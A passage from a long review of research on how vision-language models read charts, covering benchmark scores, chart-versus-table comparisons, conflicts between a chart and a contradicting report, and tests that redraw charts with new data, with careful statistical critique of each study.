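from the notes, and it scored 15.2%. One of the published examples suggests why. The chart plots foods as dots, by calories per gram and by cost per 100 calories, and the question asks which meat gives the most weight for five dollars. Its label is "text", because the reasoning is a multiplication. But a model has to read the dots against the axes before it has anything to multiply. The label describes what happens after the values are known.

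Tang and colleagues also made charts without data labels or other text that could help answer the questions. Each chart showed three to nine distributions, lines or clusters, with questions such as "which of these is skewed to the left?". On histograms, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got steadily worse as the number of distributions grew, while people did about equally well throughout. The chance of guessing correctly also falls as distributions are added, which would explain some of the model's decline but not the gap between the model and people.

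These models are all from 2025. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a best ChartMuseum score of 73.2%, above the 63.3% reported here, but doesn't name the model. The strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher still. Models still misread charts, however. On the professional charts in *Chartography*, published in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 45.0%. In the models' written reasoning, a misread value often survived many further steps because the model kept working out its consequences instead of rechecking the chart.

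### The same data as a table and as a chart

In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the full data table. They gave 12 open models claims about experimental results and asked whether the data supported or refuted each one. The data came as a text table, a chart drawn from the same numbers, or both. The claims in SciTabAlign+ came from scientific papers, and annotators wrote new claims for ChartMimic+ while looking at the chart and its table.

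The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "refuted", so a model can't do well by favouring one label. The SciTabAlign+ columns use plain bar charts.

| Model | SciTabAlign+: table | Chart | Both | ChartMimic+: table | Chart | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 70.7 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 64.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 94.7 |
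| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 61.1 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 87.1 |

These models scored 16 to 19 points higher with tables than with charts on the first set, and at most 4 points higher on the second, where the smallest model did better with charts. So the gap depends heavily on the claims. The SciTabAlign+ claims were written about tables in the original papers, and a program drew the charts afterwards. A claim that one method beats another by 0.7 points is much harder to check from two bars than from a table.

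That can't be the whole explanation, because a person given the charts did well. Ho and colleagues gave 50 of the SciTabAlign+ claims to two master's students. The one with tables scored 94.0 and the one with charts scored 96.0. One person per format is too few for a fine comparison, but the result is enough to show that the charts usually contained the answer.

LLaVA-v1.6-34B had one of the largest gaps, scoring 61.4 with tables and 33.3 with charts on ChartMimic+, but it almost certainly gave the same answer to every chart. The set has 76 supported and 76 refuted claims, so a model that always gives the same label gets an F1 of 66.7 on that label (precision 50%, recall 100%) and zero on the other, for an average of 33.3. The published correlation between the model's answers on tables and on charts is also undefined, as it would be if one set of answers never varied. We therefore can't use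 the 28-point gap to judge how the model reads bars.

### How much the format itself costs

The main flaw of the swap design is that text may be an easier format for a language model than an image. A better score with a table could then reflect the format, even if the model can read the chart. Several studies from 2026 measure the effect of format separately by presenting text-only problems as pictures that contain only words.

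Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with seven models in *Reading, Not Thinking*. The table below gives the models' accuracies in percent on grade-school maths problems. For the last column, the model first transcribed the picture and then solved its own transcription in a separate request.

| Model | Typed text | Picture of the text | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
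| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when problems were shown as pictures of the text instead of typed. It recovered all 63 points when it copied out the words first, so it could evidently read the pictures. Its answers averaged 617 characters for typed problems but 32 for pictures, where it stated a number without working the problem out. After Sun, Yuan and colleagues trained it on its own solutions to the typed problems, paired with the pictures, it scored 92.7%.

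The other rows show that transcription can change a model's score. GPT-5.2 lost 28 points when it worked from its own transcription, while Pixtral-12B gained 47. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the instructions were inside the picture and 4.5% when they were typed beside it. Even changing the font moved some scores by up to 38 points. An experimenter who found a gap this big between a chart and a table could mistake it for evidence about chart reading.

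Models don't always do better with text than with images. On questions about scientific articles, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from the typed text and 77.3% from images of the pages, even though Sun, Yuan and colleagues had removed the questions that depended on tables and figures. They suggest this is because models see many real documents in training.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, used a similar design and split the loss with the same kind of arithmetic as above. If T is the accuracy on typed text, E the accuracy on the model's own transcription and V the accuracy on the picture, then

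T − V = (T − E) + (E − V).

The first bracket is the accuracy lost through misreading, and the second is the accuracy lost by reasoning from pixels after reading correctly. For Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 competition maths problems, T was 75.5%, E was 76.4% and V was 70.9%. Misreading therefore caused no loss (−0.9 points), and reasoning from pixels lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

They add that 92% of this model's wrong answers to pictures were on problems it had transcribed correctly. That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. The model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so 97% of its wrong answers would fall on those even if misreading had no effect. Misreading did seem to hurt, since the model got 11 of the 16 mistranscribed problems wrong, compared with 27% of those it transcribed correctly. It also gets about a quarter of the problems wrong when they are typed.

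The two studies disagree about the cause. Sun, Yuan and colleagues blame the short answers. Lau and colleagues think vectors from an image don't trigger the reasoning the model can do on text, and say their checks ruled out answer length. Both could be right about their own models and problems.

Newer and stronger models lose less accuracy when pictures replace typed text, but Lau and colleagues still found a drop in models released in spring and summer 2026. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 82.0% with typed text to 77.8% with pictures, and Qwen3.6-27B fell from 73.9% to 65.6%. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), the drop ranged from 31.0 points for the worst model to 0.3 for the best. *TokenSwap* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length also tend to lose less.

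So a change of format can by itself lower a model's score by about four to ten points, and a gap of that size between a chart and a table is little evidence of whether the model can read bars. Claude's 46-point gap on ChartMuseum is harder to explain that way, and it runs in the opposite direction, with a higher score on the image than on the text.

### What a text version loses, and what it leaks

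Whoever writes the text version of a chart can leave out details the question needs or add information the picture doesn't show. *ChemArgus* (2026) compares real chemistry figures with descriptions written by the people who made the benchmark. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the real figures than with the descriptions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.0 points higher. The paper says that both versions have the same content, so the gap "measures the modality alone". But a person who lists the peaks in a spectrum has already done some of the reading for the model, so part of the gap may come from that help.

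The most thorough look at this problem is Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, which came out in September. It uses flowcharts (boxes joined by arrows), so its results may not carry over to bar or line charts. The researchers took 240 flowcharts that had come with the source data behind them and asked three questions about each, such as which boxes lead directly into box D, or how many arrows the shortest path between two boxes has. Qwen3.5-122B answered every question from three inputs:

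1. The image.
2. A structured text version that the same model had extracted from the image without seeing the question.
3. A text version made from the flowchart's source data.

The model answered 27 to 29% of the questions correctly from the image (the range reflects 11 missing responses), 22.8% from the text it produced from the image, and 87.1% from the source text. It can answer such questions when it has the right text, but it mostly can't extract that text from the image. Using its own text was slightly less accurate than using the image directly.

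Some of the extracted texts were malformed, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues had the model redo those. The number of usable texts rose from 196 to 238 out of 240, and accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Most of the texts were still missing something important. The gap between the extracted text and the source text also grew with flowchart size, from 39 points on flowcharts with at most ten boxes to 85 points on those with more than twenty.

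A text version can be nearly perfect and still useless for a particular question. One experiment altered the source text of 60 other flowcharts. The model gave the original answer only 3.5% of the time when the experiment reversed an arrow that the answer depended on, but 92.4% of the time when it reversed an arrow that didn't matter. The low first figure shows that the model follows the text it is given, since the altered text supports a different answer. So the share of arrows that an extraction gets right is a poor guide to whether it can replace the picture.

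The source text also leaked. Of the 720 questions, 124 asked for the relation between two boxes where the source data had the label "connectedTo", and the image often showed only an unlabelled line. The model got 123 of these right from the source text and none from the image or from its own text. No amount of looking would have produced that word. Leaving these questions out gives a fairer comparison:

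| Input | All 720 questions | Without the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 27.2% | 32.9% |
| Model's own text | 22.8% | 27.5% |
| Source text | 87.1% | 84.6% |

The image row counts missing responses as wrong. The leak accounts for about 8 of the 60 points between the image and the source text. Format may still account for some of the rest, because the extracted text and the source text were laid out differently, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out.

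The gap did not appear on 200 flowcharts from a collection called QZhou. With that collection's own questions, the model scored 69.8% from the image, 71.0% from its own text and 67.7% from the source. The perfect text did not help here, so the gap on the first set reflects those particular diagrams and questions as well as the model's ability to read images.

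## Giving the model a chart and a text that disagree

Removing an input shows what a model can do without it, but not which input the model follows when it has both. To find that out, researchers build a *source conflict*, a test item whose image and text support different answers.

Suppose Brackwell's chart shows 2023 sales of $48 million, but the report beside it says that sales rose 45% that year from $40 million, which would make them $58 million. Whether a model answers 48 or 58 shows whether it used the chart or the report.

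The experimenter has to choose the numbers carefully. An answer of 40 would be uninformative, because 40 is both the 2022 bar and the starting figure in the report. And if 48 is Brackwell's real figure, a model could answer 48 from memory and appear to have followed the chart.

### 229 charts, each with a report that contradicts it

*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) pairs 229 ChartQA charts with written reports that support a different number. For a question about California's poverty rate in 2019, the chart supports 11.8 and the report supports 14.8. Wherever possible, the report's number appears nowhere on the chart, so a model can't arrive at it by misreading another value.

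They left out questions that depend on colour, position or bar height, such as one about "the rightmost upper bar", because these can't be reliably answered from the source table alone. The remaining questions mostly involve looking up named values and doing arithmetic with them, and are the ChartQA questions that need the drawn marks least.

The prompt tells the model that it has "two conflicting evidence sources", Source A and Source B, and that neither is privileged. It asks for a single value with no explanation. The chart comes first, as Source A, in about half of the items, so neither the label nor the order favours the chart or the text overall.

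Ghosh and colleagues then damage one source step by step and leave the other clean. They either blur the chart or corrupt the report by deleting some characters and replacing others with random letters or digits. The last column gives the chance that all four characters of "14.8" are unchanged.

| Level | Damage to the chart | Share of the report's characters damaged | "14.8" survives |
|---|---|---|---|
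| Clean | None | 0% | 100% |
| Light | Slight blur | 8% | 72% |
| Moderate | More blur, some noise | 18% | 45% |
| Heavy | Strong blur and noise, less contrast | 35% | 18% |

### The preference margin

A generated answer is all or nothing. A model that leans slightly towards the chart and a model that is certain of it both answer 11.8. So Ghosh and colleagues also measure how probable each answer is according to the model. Their preference margin is

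m = log p(a_T) / |a_T| − log p(a_I) / |a_I|,

where a_T is the report's answer, a_I is the chart's answer, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. Each term is an average log-probability per token, which reduces the advantage that short answers would otherwise have. A positive margin favours the report and a negative one favours the chart.

They compare the margin with both sources clean to the margin after heavy damage:

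R_chart = m(chart damaged) − m(clean),

R_report = m(clean) − m(report damaged).

R_report and R_chart are both positive when the model moves towards the source that is still legible. The asymmetry is A = R_report − R_chart, which is negative when damaging the chart moves the model more than damaging the report does.

Suppose a model cuts "11.8" and "14.8" into four tokens each, and the average log-probabilities are as follows.

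| Condition | 14.8 (report) | 11.8 (chart) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Chart heavily damaged | −0.4 | −1.9 | +1.5 |
| Report heavily damaged | −2.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 |

When both sources are clean, the margin is −1.0 per token, or −4 over the whole answer, so 11.8 is about 55 (e⁴) times as probable as 14.8. Damaging the chart changes the margin by 2.5 and damaging the report changes it by 1.0, so the asymmetry is 1.0 − 2.5 = −1.5.

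### Charts, pictures of tables, and arithmetic

Ghosh and colleagues scored six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in this way. The table gives the median over items. (A median of differences isn't the difference of two medians, so the third column isn't exactly the second minus the first.)

| Model | R_chart | R_report | A, charts | A, pictures of tables | A, arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
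| Qwen2-VL-2B | 2.96 | 1.69 | −1.22 | −0.97 | +1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.24 | 1.78 | −1.36 | −1.70 | +0.06 |
| Idefics3-8B | 7.38 | 4.48 | −2.18 | −2.00 | +3.88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 2.75 | 1.51 | −1.16 | −0.90 | +1.95 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.98 | 1.59 | −0.28 | −0.39 | +0.62 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 3.45 | 2.56 | −0.96 | −0.70 | +1.31 |

On the chart items, all six models moved away from a damaged chart more than from a damaged report, with asymmetries from −0.28 to −2.18.

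The arithmetic items use word problems from two school-maths sets, GSM8K and SVAMP. Ghosh and colleagues drew one problem as a picture of text and typed a different problem beside it. In their example, an answer of 18 follows the picture and 3 follows the typed text. On these items the pattern reversed for five of the six models, whose answers shifted more when the typed text was damaged than when the picture was. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the exception, with an asymmetry near zero on GSM8K and −0.73 on SVAMP.

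A conflicting chart item gives the model two pieces of evidence about one question, while a conflicting arithmetic item gives it two questions, and it answers one of them. A model trained mostly on typed questions may treat the typed problem as the one it is supposed to solve.

To check whether bars and lines caused the result on charts, Ghosh and colleagues replaced each chart with a same-size image of its data table. The asymmetry stayed negative for all six models. For four of them, the difference between chart and table was within the noise. For the other two, the asymmetry clearly changed, but in opposite directions.

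This control also leaves open whether the models that followed the chart read its bars. A model that only copies printed numbers would behave the same way with a table as with a chart that has its values written on it.

### The asymmetry partly records where a model started

The asymmetry depends on how sensitive a model is to blur, but also heavily on which source the model preferred before anything was damaged. This is easiest to see with generated answers, where each shift is a change in the share of answers that follow one source.

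Let p₀ be the share that follows the report when both sources are clean. Blurring the chart can't raise that share above 1, and corrupting the report can't lower it below 0. Therefore

R_chart ≤ 1 − p₀ and R_report ≤ p₀.

A model that already follows the chart on 96% of items (p₀ = 0.96) can shift toward it by at most 4 points when the report is degraded. In the published figures, the two shifts add up to between 0.96 and 0.99 for every model, so heavy damage to either source moved nearly all the answers to the other. The asymmetry is then about 2p₀ − 1, which adds almost no information beyond p₀.

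The two inequalities also pin p₀ down closely, which gives the most direct result in the study, the share of answers that followed the chart when both sources were clean:

| Model | Items | Followed the chart, both clean | A, generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 188 | 96% | −0.92 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 93 | 92–96% | −0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 113 | 93–95% | −0.88 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 73 | 81–82% | −0.63 |
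| Idefics3-8B | 162 | 72–75% | −0.48 |
| InternVL2-8B | 105 | 29–32% | +0.39 |

(The items are those where the model's answer matched one of the two sources in every condition. Phi-3.5-Vision had only nine of them. Ghosh and colleagues could test InternVL2 only through its generated answers.)

So five of these six models usually gave the chart's number although a report beside it stated another one. InternVL2 mostly followed the report.

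The margin has no such strict ceiling, but the starting point counts twice in it as well. Rearranging the definitions gives

A = 2m(clean) − m(chart damaged) − m(report damaged).

In the example above, that is −2.0 − 1.5 + 2.0 = −1.5. A negative asymmetry can therefore come from greater sensitivity to a damaged chart, an initial preference for the chart, or both.

The models evidently needed to see the chart's number to give it, because they switched to the report's number when the chart was blurred. Memory could in principle explain a preference for the chart, since its number is real and the report's is invented, but a model that had recalled California's poverty rate would have kept giving it after the blurring.

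### Two newer models

Ghosh and colleagues repeated the chart test with GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, with the models' reasoning set to the minimum. The companies' interfaces don't return the probabilities needed to compute the margin, so this test uses only generated answers.

Both models showed the same pattern as most of the open ones. The 95% interval for the asymmetry was −0.97 to −0.87 for GPT-5.6-Luna and −0.85 to −0.68 for Gemini-3.5-Flash, on a scale with a minimum of −1. With a lightly blurred chart, only 3.5% of GPT-5.6-Luna's answers and 14.4% of Gemini's followed the report. Both models followed the report much more often once the blur was moderate or heavy.

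GPT-5.6-Luna was also tested on 300 of the arithmetic conflicts. Its asymmetry there was +0.29, in the opposite direction. It followed the typed problem in 65.9% of its clean answers in one run and 60.2% in another. The asymmetry is 0.317 with the first run as the baseline and 0.203 with the second, almost exactly the 0.318 and 0.204 that 2p₀ − 1 gives. This model's arithmetic result is therefore almost entirely a mild preference for typed text.

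### What this test can't settle

The report states its value directly, next to values for other years or categories, so a model only has to match words to use it. With a chart, the model may also have to find the right bar and work out its value. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources are not equally direct.

The two kinds of damage aren't equally severe. To adjust for this, they gave each model one damaged source at a time, measured how much accuracy it lost, and divided the shift in margin by that loss. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the result was 2.90 for charts and 1.74 for reports. The chart figure was higher for all six models, although each estimate rests on only three levels of damage.

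This adjustment can't remove one difference between blurring and corruption. A blurred number is hard to read, but a corrupted number may be legible and wrong, as when "14.8" loses its first character and becomes "4.8". A model that copies "4.8" has followed the report, but the generated-answer comparison leaves its answer out because it matches neither the chart's value nor the report's original one.

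The margin is also an imperfect stand-in for a model's answer. The margin and the answer pointed to the same source in 75.4% of 26,893 cases, ranging from 59% to 86% depending on the model and on which source was damaged. But those cases are all arithmetic problems, which the models worked through before answering, while the margin scores an answer given with no working. Agreement may well be higher on charts, where neither measure involves any working.

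Finally, the model is told in the prompt that the chart and text disagree, and it must give one value. The test therefore can't show whether a model would mention the disagreement without being told, which a person who pastes in a chart and an outdated report would want it to do. The answers also can't show whether a model that gives the report's number still represents the chart's number internally. Finding that out requires measuring the model's internal activity.

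### Studies that found trust in text

In the best-known earlier study, *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that vision-language models have "blind faith in text". They had GPT-4o write two descriptions for each question, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. They then gave the models the image with one of these descriptions and a warning that the text might contain errors.

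Their text preference ratio is

p_text / (p_text + p_image),

the share of answers that agree with the text among all the answers that agree with either source. They calculate it only on items where the model gives different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. The table shows what happened with the wrong descriptions, in percent. The documents are scanned pages, the maths questions come with images, and the web pages are screenshots beside page code that names the wrong brand, as a phishing site's might.

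| Model | Accuracy on documents, no added text | With wrong text | Text preference: documents | Maths | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0 | 84.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 73.6 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 | 57.5 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4 | 38.2 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6 | 10.0 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |

The phrase "blind faith" fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B fairly well but hardly fits Claude Sonnet. On documents, five of the ten models that Deng and colleagues tested followed the text less than half the time. Every model in the table except LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text far more often on maths than on documents.

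The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither source. On photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B had a text preference of only 29%, but its accuracy fell by 41%, from 85.5% to 50.8%. Much of that loss probably came from answers that matched neither the image nor the text.

*When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) tested four open models on CMC-Bench, a set of 3,768 items from ChartQA and from MMMU, which contains college-level questions with images. The models answered under four conditions: both sources right, only the image right, only the text right, and neither right. Accuracy was 0.17 to 0.46 lower when the sources conflicted than when they agreed. The models tended to favour either the image or the text regardless of which was correct, and those that favoured the text did particularly badly when only the image was right.

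The condition where only the text is right helps distinguish a model that prefers plausible numbers from one that prefers images. The two can look alike in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, where the chart always has the true number. CMC-Bench also lets models decline to answer. Qwen3-VL-4B declined on 31.7% of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave answers that neither source supported on 51.9%. Some tests count both as "hallucination", which treats a cautious model like one that makes up answers.

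Models can also prefer the text when the sources don't strictly contradict each other. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation on Chart-based Documents*, wrote 100 questions that a model could answer from either source, but more precisely from one than the other. A text might say "one third" where the chart showed 35.2%. The models tended to answer from the text even when the chart was more exact. GPT-4o pointed out in 23% of its responses that the information appeared twice, and smaller models did so less often.

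Noticing a contradiction between an image and a text is a separate skill. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tested it with photographs and false captions and found that models had substantial limitations, though training on such examples helped a lot.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the difference in results comes from the models. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) gave eight models charts from scientific papers with captions that contained two or three false claims, and asked for a description. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the chart over the caption on 89% of the false claims, Llama 4 Maverick on 74%, the three Qwen3-VL models on 30 to 54%, and Phi-4 Multimodal on 5%.

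Oamen and colleagues attribute models' acceptance of false captions to training that teaches them to trust the context they receive, not to weak chart reading. They cite Gemma 3, which they say resisted false captions better than Phi-4 despite writing worse descriptions. But by their own scores, Gemma's descriptions were better, at 69.1 to Phi-4's 62.2. Phi-4 also answered only 8.6% of the chart questions correctly, so relying on the caption may have been the best it could do. The pattern has an exception, though, since Qwen3-VL-8B resisted better than the larger Qwen3-VL-30B.

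How sure a model is of each source matters as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tested this with pictures of coloured shapes and sentences that gave a shape another colour. They made the picture harder by hiding or shrinking the shape, and the sentence harder by making it indirect ("the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings"). They then measured the model's uncertainty H from each source alone, as the entropy of its answer, and combined the two:

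ΔH = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image).

If H is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, ΔH is −1, which means the text is the easier source. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The balance point, the value of ΔH at which a model followed each source half the time, was near or above zero for the LLaVA models and below zero for the Qwen models, which kept following the image even when the text was somewhat easier. In this example, a Qwen model with a balance point of −1.4 would still favour the image, while a LLaVA model with a balance point of 0 would favour the text.

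An overall preference ratio depends on both a model's balance point and the difficulty of the items. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, mostly because it found more of these pictures easy. When the difficulty was equal, Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images. Differences in item difficulty may also explain why *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) found that most of 20 models preferred text on a different set of 2,000 conflicts, with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 as the exceptions.

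How easy each source is to read also helps reconcile Deng's result with Ghosh's. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) followed the text on 88% of Deng's documents but the chart on about 81% of Ghosh's usable items. GPT-4o wrote Deng's descriptions to answer the question, which makes the text about as easy as it can be. Ghosh's reports mix the number in with others, and ChartQA charts are fairly easy to read. The comparison is imperfect because Ghosh's 73 usable items are a selected group and the prompts differed. Prompts can matter, since presenting the sources as equals cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's asymmetry on the arithmetic items from 0.81 to 0.06. Order can matter too, since Phi-3.5 trusted text more when it came before the image.

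An average can also hide how a model combines the sources. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models read a value from an image while a sentence gave an interval that disagreed slightly with it. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. According to the paper, an average weight of 0.3 on the image therefore often means that a model copies the text most of the time and reads the image the rest of the time, rather than blending the two.

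A model's reliance on charts therefore varies from test to test. GPT-5.6-Luna mostly followed the typed problem in arithmetic, but almost always followed a lightly blurred chart over a clean report. None of these studies used price charts. A candlestick chart prints few of its values, so a model should be less sure of it than of a table of the same prices, and would probably favor the table when the two disagree. An experimenter could test this by reversing the trend in the table without changing the candles.

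## Redrawing the chart with different data

Even without a contradictory report or any other text beside the chart, a model may answer from a memorized version of the chart or a prior expectation instead of the image. To test for this, researchers use a *counterfactual chart*, which keeps the original layout and question but shows different data. They then have to work out the right answer again.

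Suppose somebody redraws Brackwell's 2023 bar at 33 instead of 48. The right answer to "What were Brackwell's sales in 2023?" is now 33, and a model that still answers 48 is not getting its answer from the bar.

### How Chartographer redraws a chart

Li and colleagues' charts with invented data were an early version of this test. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) automated it for published benchmarks. It kept 440 questions about 321 charts: 150 questions from ChartQA, 148 from CharXiv and 142 from ChartMuseum. Most of the charts it dropped were too dense for anyone to recover the values or had unusual designs, such as energy-flow diagrams.

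Each question goes through five steps, and GPT-5.2 writes all the code.

1. GPT-5.2 looks at the chart and writes a data file (values, labels, categories) and a separate Python program that draws the chart from that file.
2. The program redraws the chart, and GPT-5.2 compares the result with the original and corrects it, up to five times. The researchers decide the doubtful cases themselves. The accepted result is the *reconstruction*, a new drawing of the old data.
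3. GPT-5.2 writes a generator that fills the same data file with new values. Ten random seeds give ten *variants*.
4. GPT-5.2 writes another program that computes the answer from the data file, so nobody has to read the answer off the picture.
5. The question stays word for word the same, unless the new data would make it unanswerable.

For Brackwell, the data file would hold 40 for 2022 and 48 for 2023. One seed might replace these with 51 and 33, and the answer program would look up the 2023 entry and return 33.

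Every question therefore comes with 12 images. Jiang and colleagues gave them to 15 models and asked for a short explanation followed by an answer. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer matched the computed one. Two other models rescored the ChartMuseum answers, and each pair of the three judges agreed on about 98% of them.

### Correct updates, stale answers and new wrong answers

Three of the measures are plain accuracies, on the originals, the reconstructions and the variants. The fourth, *conditional variant accuracy*, counts only the variants of questions that the model answered correctly on the original chart. If a model gets 60 of 100 originals right and then gets 420 of their 600 variants right, its conditional variant accuracy is 70%.

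The other 180 answers are wrong in one of two ways. A *stale answer* repeats the model's answer for the original chart. A *new wrong answer* matches neither the old answer nor the new correct one. With the Brackwell bar redrawn at 33, an answer of 48 would be stale and an answer of 36 would be a new wrong answer.

The table gives averages in percent for the nine proprietary and six open models. The last three columns cover only questions that each model got right on the original.

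| Benchmark | Models | Originals | Reconstructions | Variants | Correct update | New wrong answer | Stale answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 91.6 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| | Open | 83.1 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 59.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 72.6 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| | Open | 35.2 | 37.5 | 34.6 | 47.3 | 37.8 | 14.9 |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 56.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 57.9 | 32.7 | 9.4 |
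| | Open | 27.5 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 15.8 |

The proprietary models scored 3 points lower on ChartQA and 12 points lower on ChartMuseum when the charts were redrawn with new data. The ChartMuseum drop was statistically significant for seven of the nine models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 52.9%, and GPT-5.4 from 70.4% to 55.4%.

On CharXiv, no model's score dropped significantly, and the proprietary models' average rose by 2 points. But the reconstructions are a better baseline than the originals, because they were redrawn cleanly, like the variants. The proprietary models scored 65.0% on the reconstructions. Averaged over all 15 models, the relative change in score is +1.1% from originals to variants and −6.1% from reconstructions to variants. So the cleaner images may well hide a small drop on CharXiv.

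The models had the most trouble with questions that ChartMuseum labels as best answered from the drawn marks. Among questions they had already solved on the original chart, the proprietary models got 46% of the variants right when the question was best answered from the marks and 79% when it was best answered from text. The open models got 33% and 48%.

### Did the redrawing itself change the difficulty?

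Many original charts are low-resolution images from the web, while the reconstructions are sharp. To see whether this difference mattered, Jiang and colleagues shrank the ChartMuseum reconstructions to 75% and 50% of their width and height and retested five GPT models. The models averaged 51.4% on the originals, 53.5% on the full-size reconstructions, 51.3% on those at three-quarters size, and 51.1% on those at half size.

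Shrinking removed the advantage, but it was only 2 points, or three questions out of 142, and could have been noise. The resizing test didn't include CharXiv, where the advantage was much bigger. GPT-4.1 mini scored 41.2% there on the originals and 62.2% on the reconstructions.

They also inspected all 142 ChartMuseum reconstructions by eye. Every question was still answerable, and they judged 138 to be about as hard as before, two easier and two harder. So the redrawing probably doesn't explain the 12-point drop. The new data must contribute to it, though new data can lower a score in several ways.

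### Solving a question once can be luck

The 57.9% in the table covers only questions that models answered correctly on the original charts, some of them perhaps by luck. The 42% failure rate may therefore overstate how often models failed on questions they could answer.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly on any chart, whatever the data. On average, it solves 70 of 100 originals and 490 of the 700 variants of those 70. Its conditional variant accuracy is therefore 70%, which is 30 points short of perfect even though changing the data did not affect its performance.

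More generally, let p be the model's chance of getting a given question right, and suppose that p is the same for the original and the variants. Then

conditional variant accuracy = mean(p²) / mean(p).

The result depends on how the luck is spread over the questions. Each of these three models scores 70% on the originals:

- One is right 70% of the time on every question, so its conditional accuracy is 0.49 / 0.70 = 70%.
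- Another always solves half the questions and solves the other half 40% of the time, which gives 0.58 / 0.70 = 83%.
- A third always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the rest, which gives 0.70 / 0.70 = 100%.

None of them does worse on new data, so 100% is the right yardstick only for the third.

A better baseline is how often a model that was right on the original chart was also right on the reconstruction, which shows the same data. Jiang and colleagues report these counts. Any drop in accuracy on the reconstruction comes from chance or small differences in the drawing. The table pools all 15 models, and its last column averages their conditional accuracies, weighted by how many originals each model solved.

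| Benchmark | Originals answered correctly | Also right on the reconstruction | Right on the variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 1,985 of 2,250 | 95% | 90% |
| CharXiv | 1,102 of 2,220 | 83% | 67% |
| ChartMuseum | 959 of 2,130 | 78% | 55% |

In all three benchmarks, about half of the shortfall appears before anyone changes the data. On ChartMuseum, the models lost 215 right answers and gained 213 when reconstructions replaced the original charts, as one would expect if many answers were close to a coin toss.

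Models solve only about half of ChartMuseum's visual questions in the first place, so a larger share of their right answers is probably luck on those questions than on text questions. Some of the 33-point gap between the two kinds of question comes from that difference.

Rewording text problems has a similar effect. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight language models and reports that when the wording changed, strong models mostly lost correct answers while weak ones mostly gained them. Strong models have more right answers to lose, so this difference doesn't imply two different weaknesses.

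Jiang and colleagues checked for randomness by running five GPT models on ChartMuseum twice more. In the first run there were 321 cases where a model solved the original and missed at least one variant. In 216 of them (67%), the same happened in both later runs. However, random answering would also repeat many of these failures. A model that gets each question right at random 70% of the time misses at least one of ten variants 97% of the time, so it would repeat (0.70 × 0.97)² = 46% of its failures in both later runs. A purely random model can't get above 51%, whatever its accuracy. The observed 67% is higher, so some failures are systematic, but chance could account for much of the repetition.

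The fall from 56.7% to 44.7% on ChartMuseum doesn't have this problem and is safer to quote, because it covers every question, not just those the model had solved.

### Variants can be harder than originals

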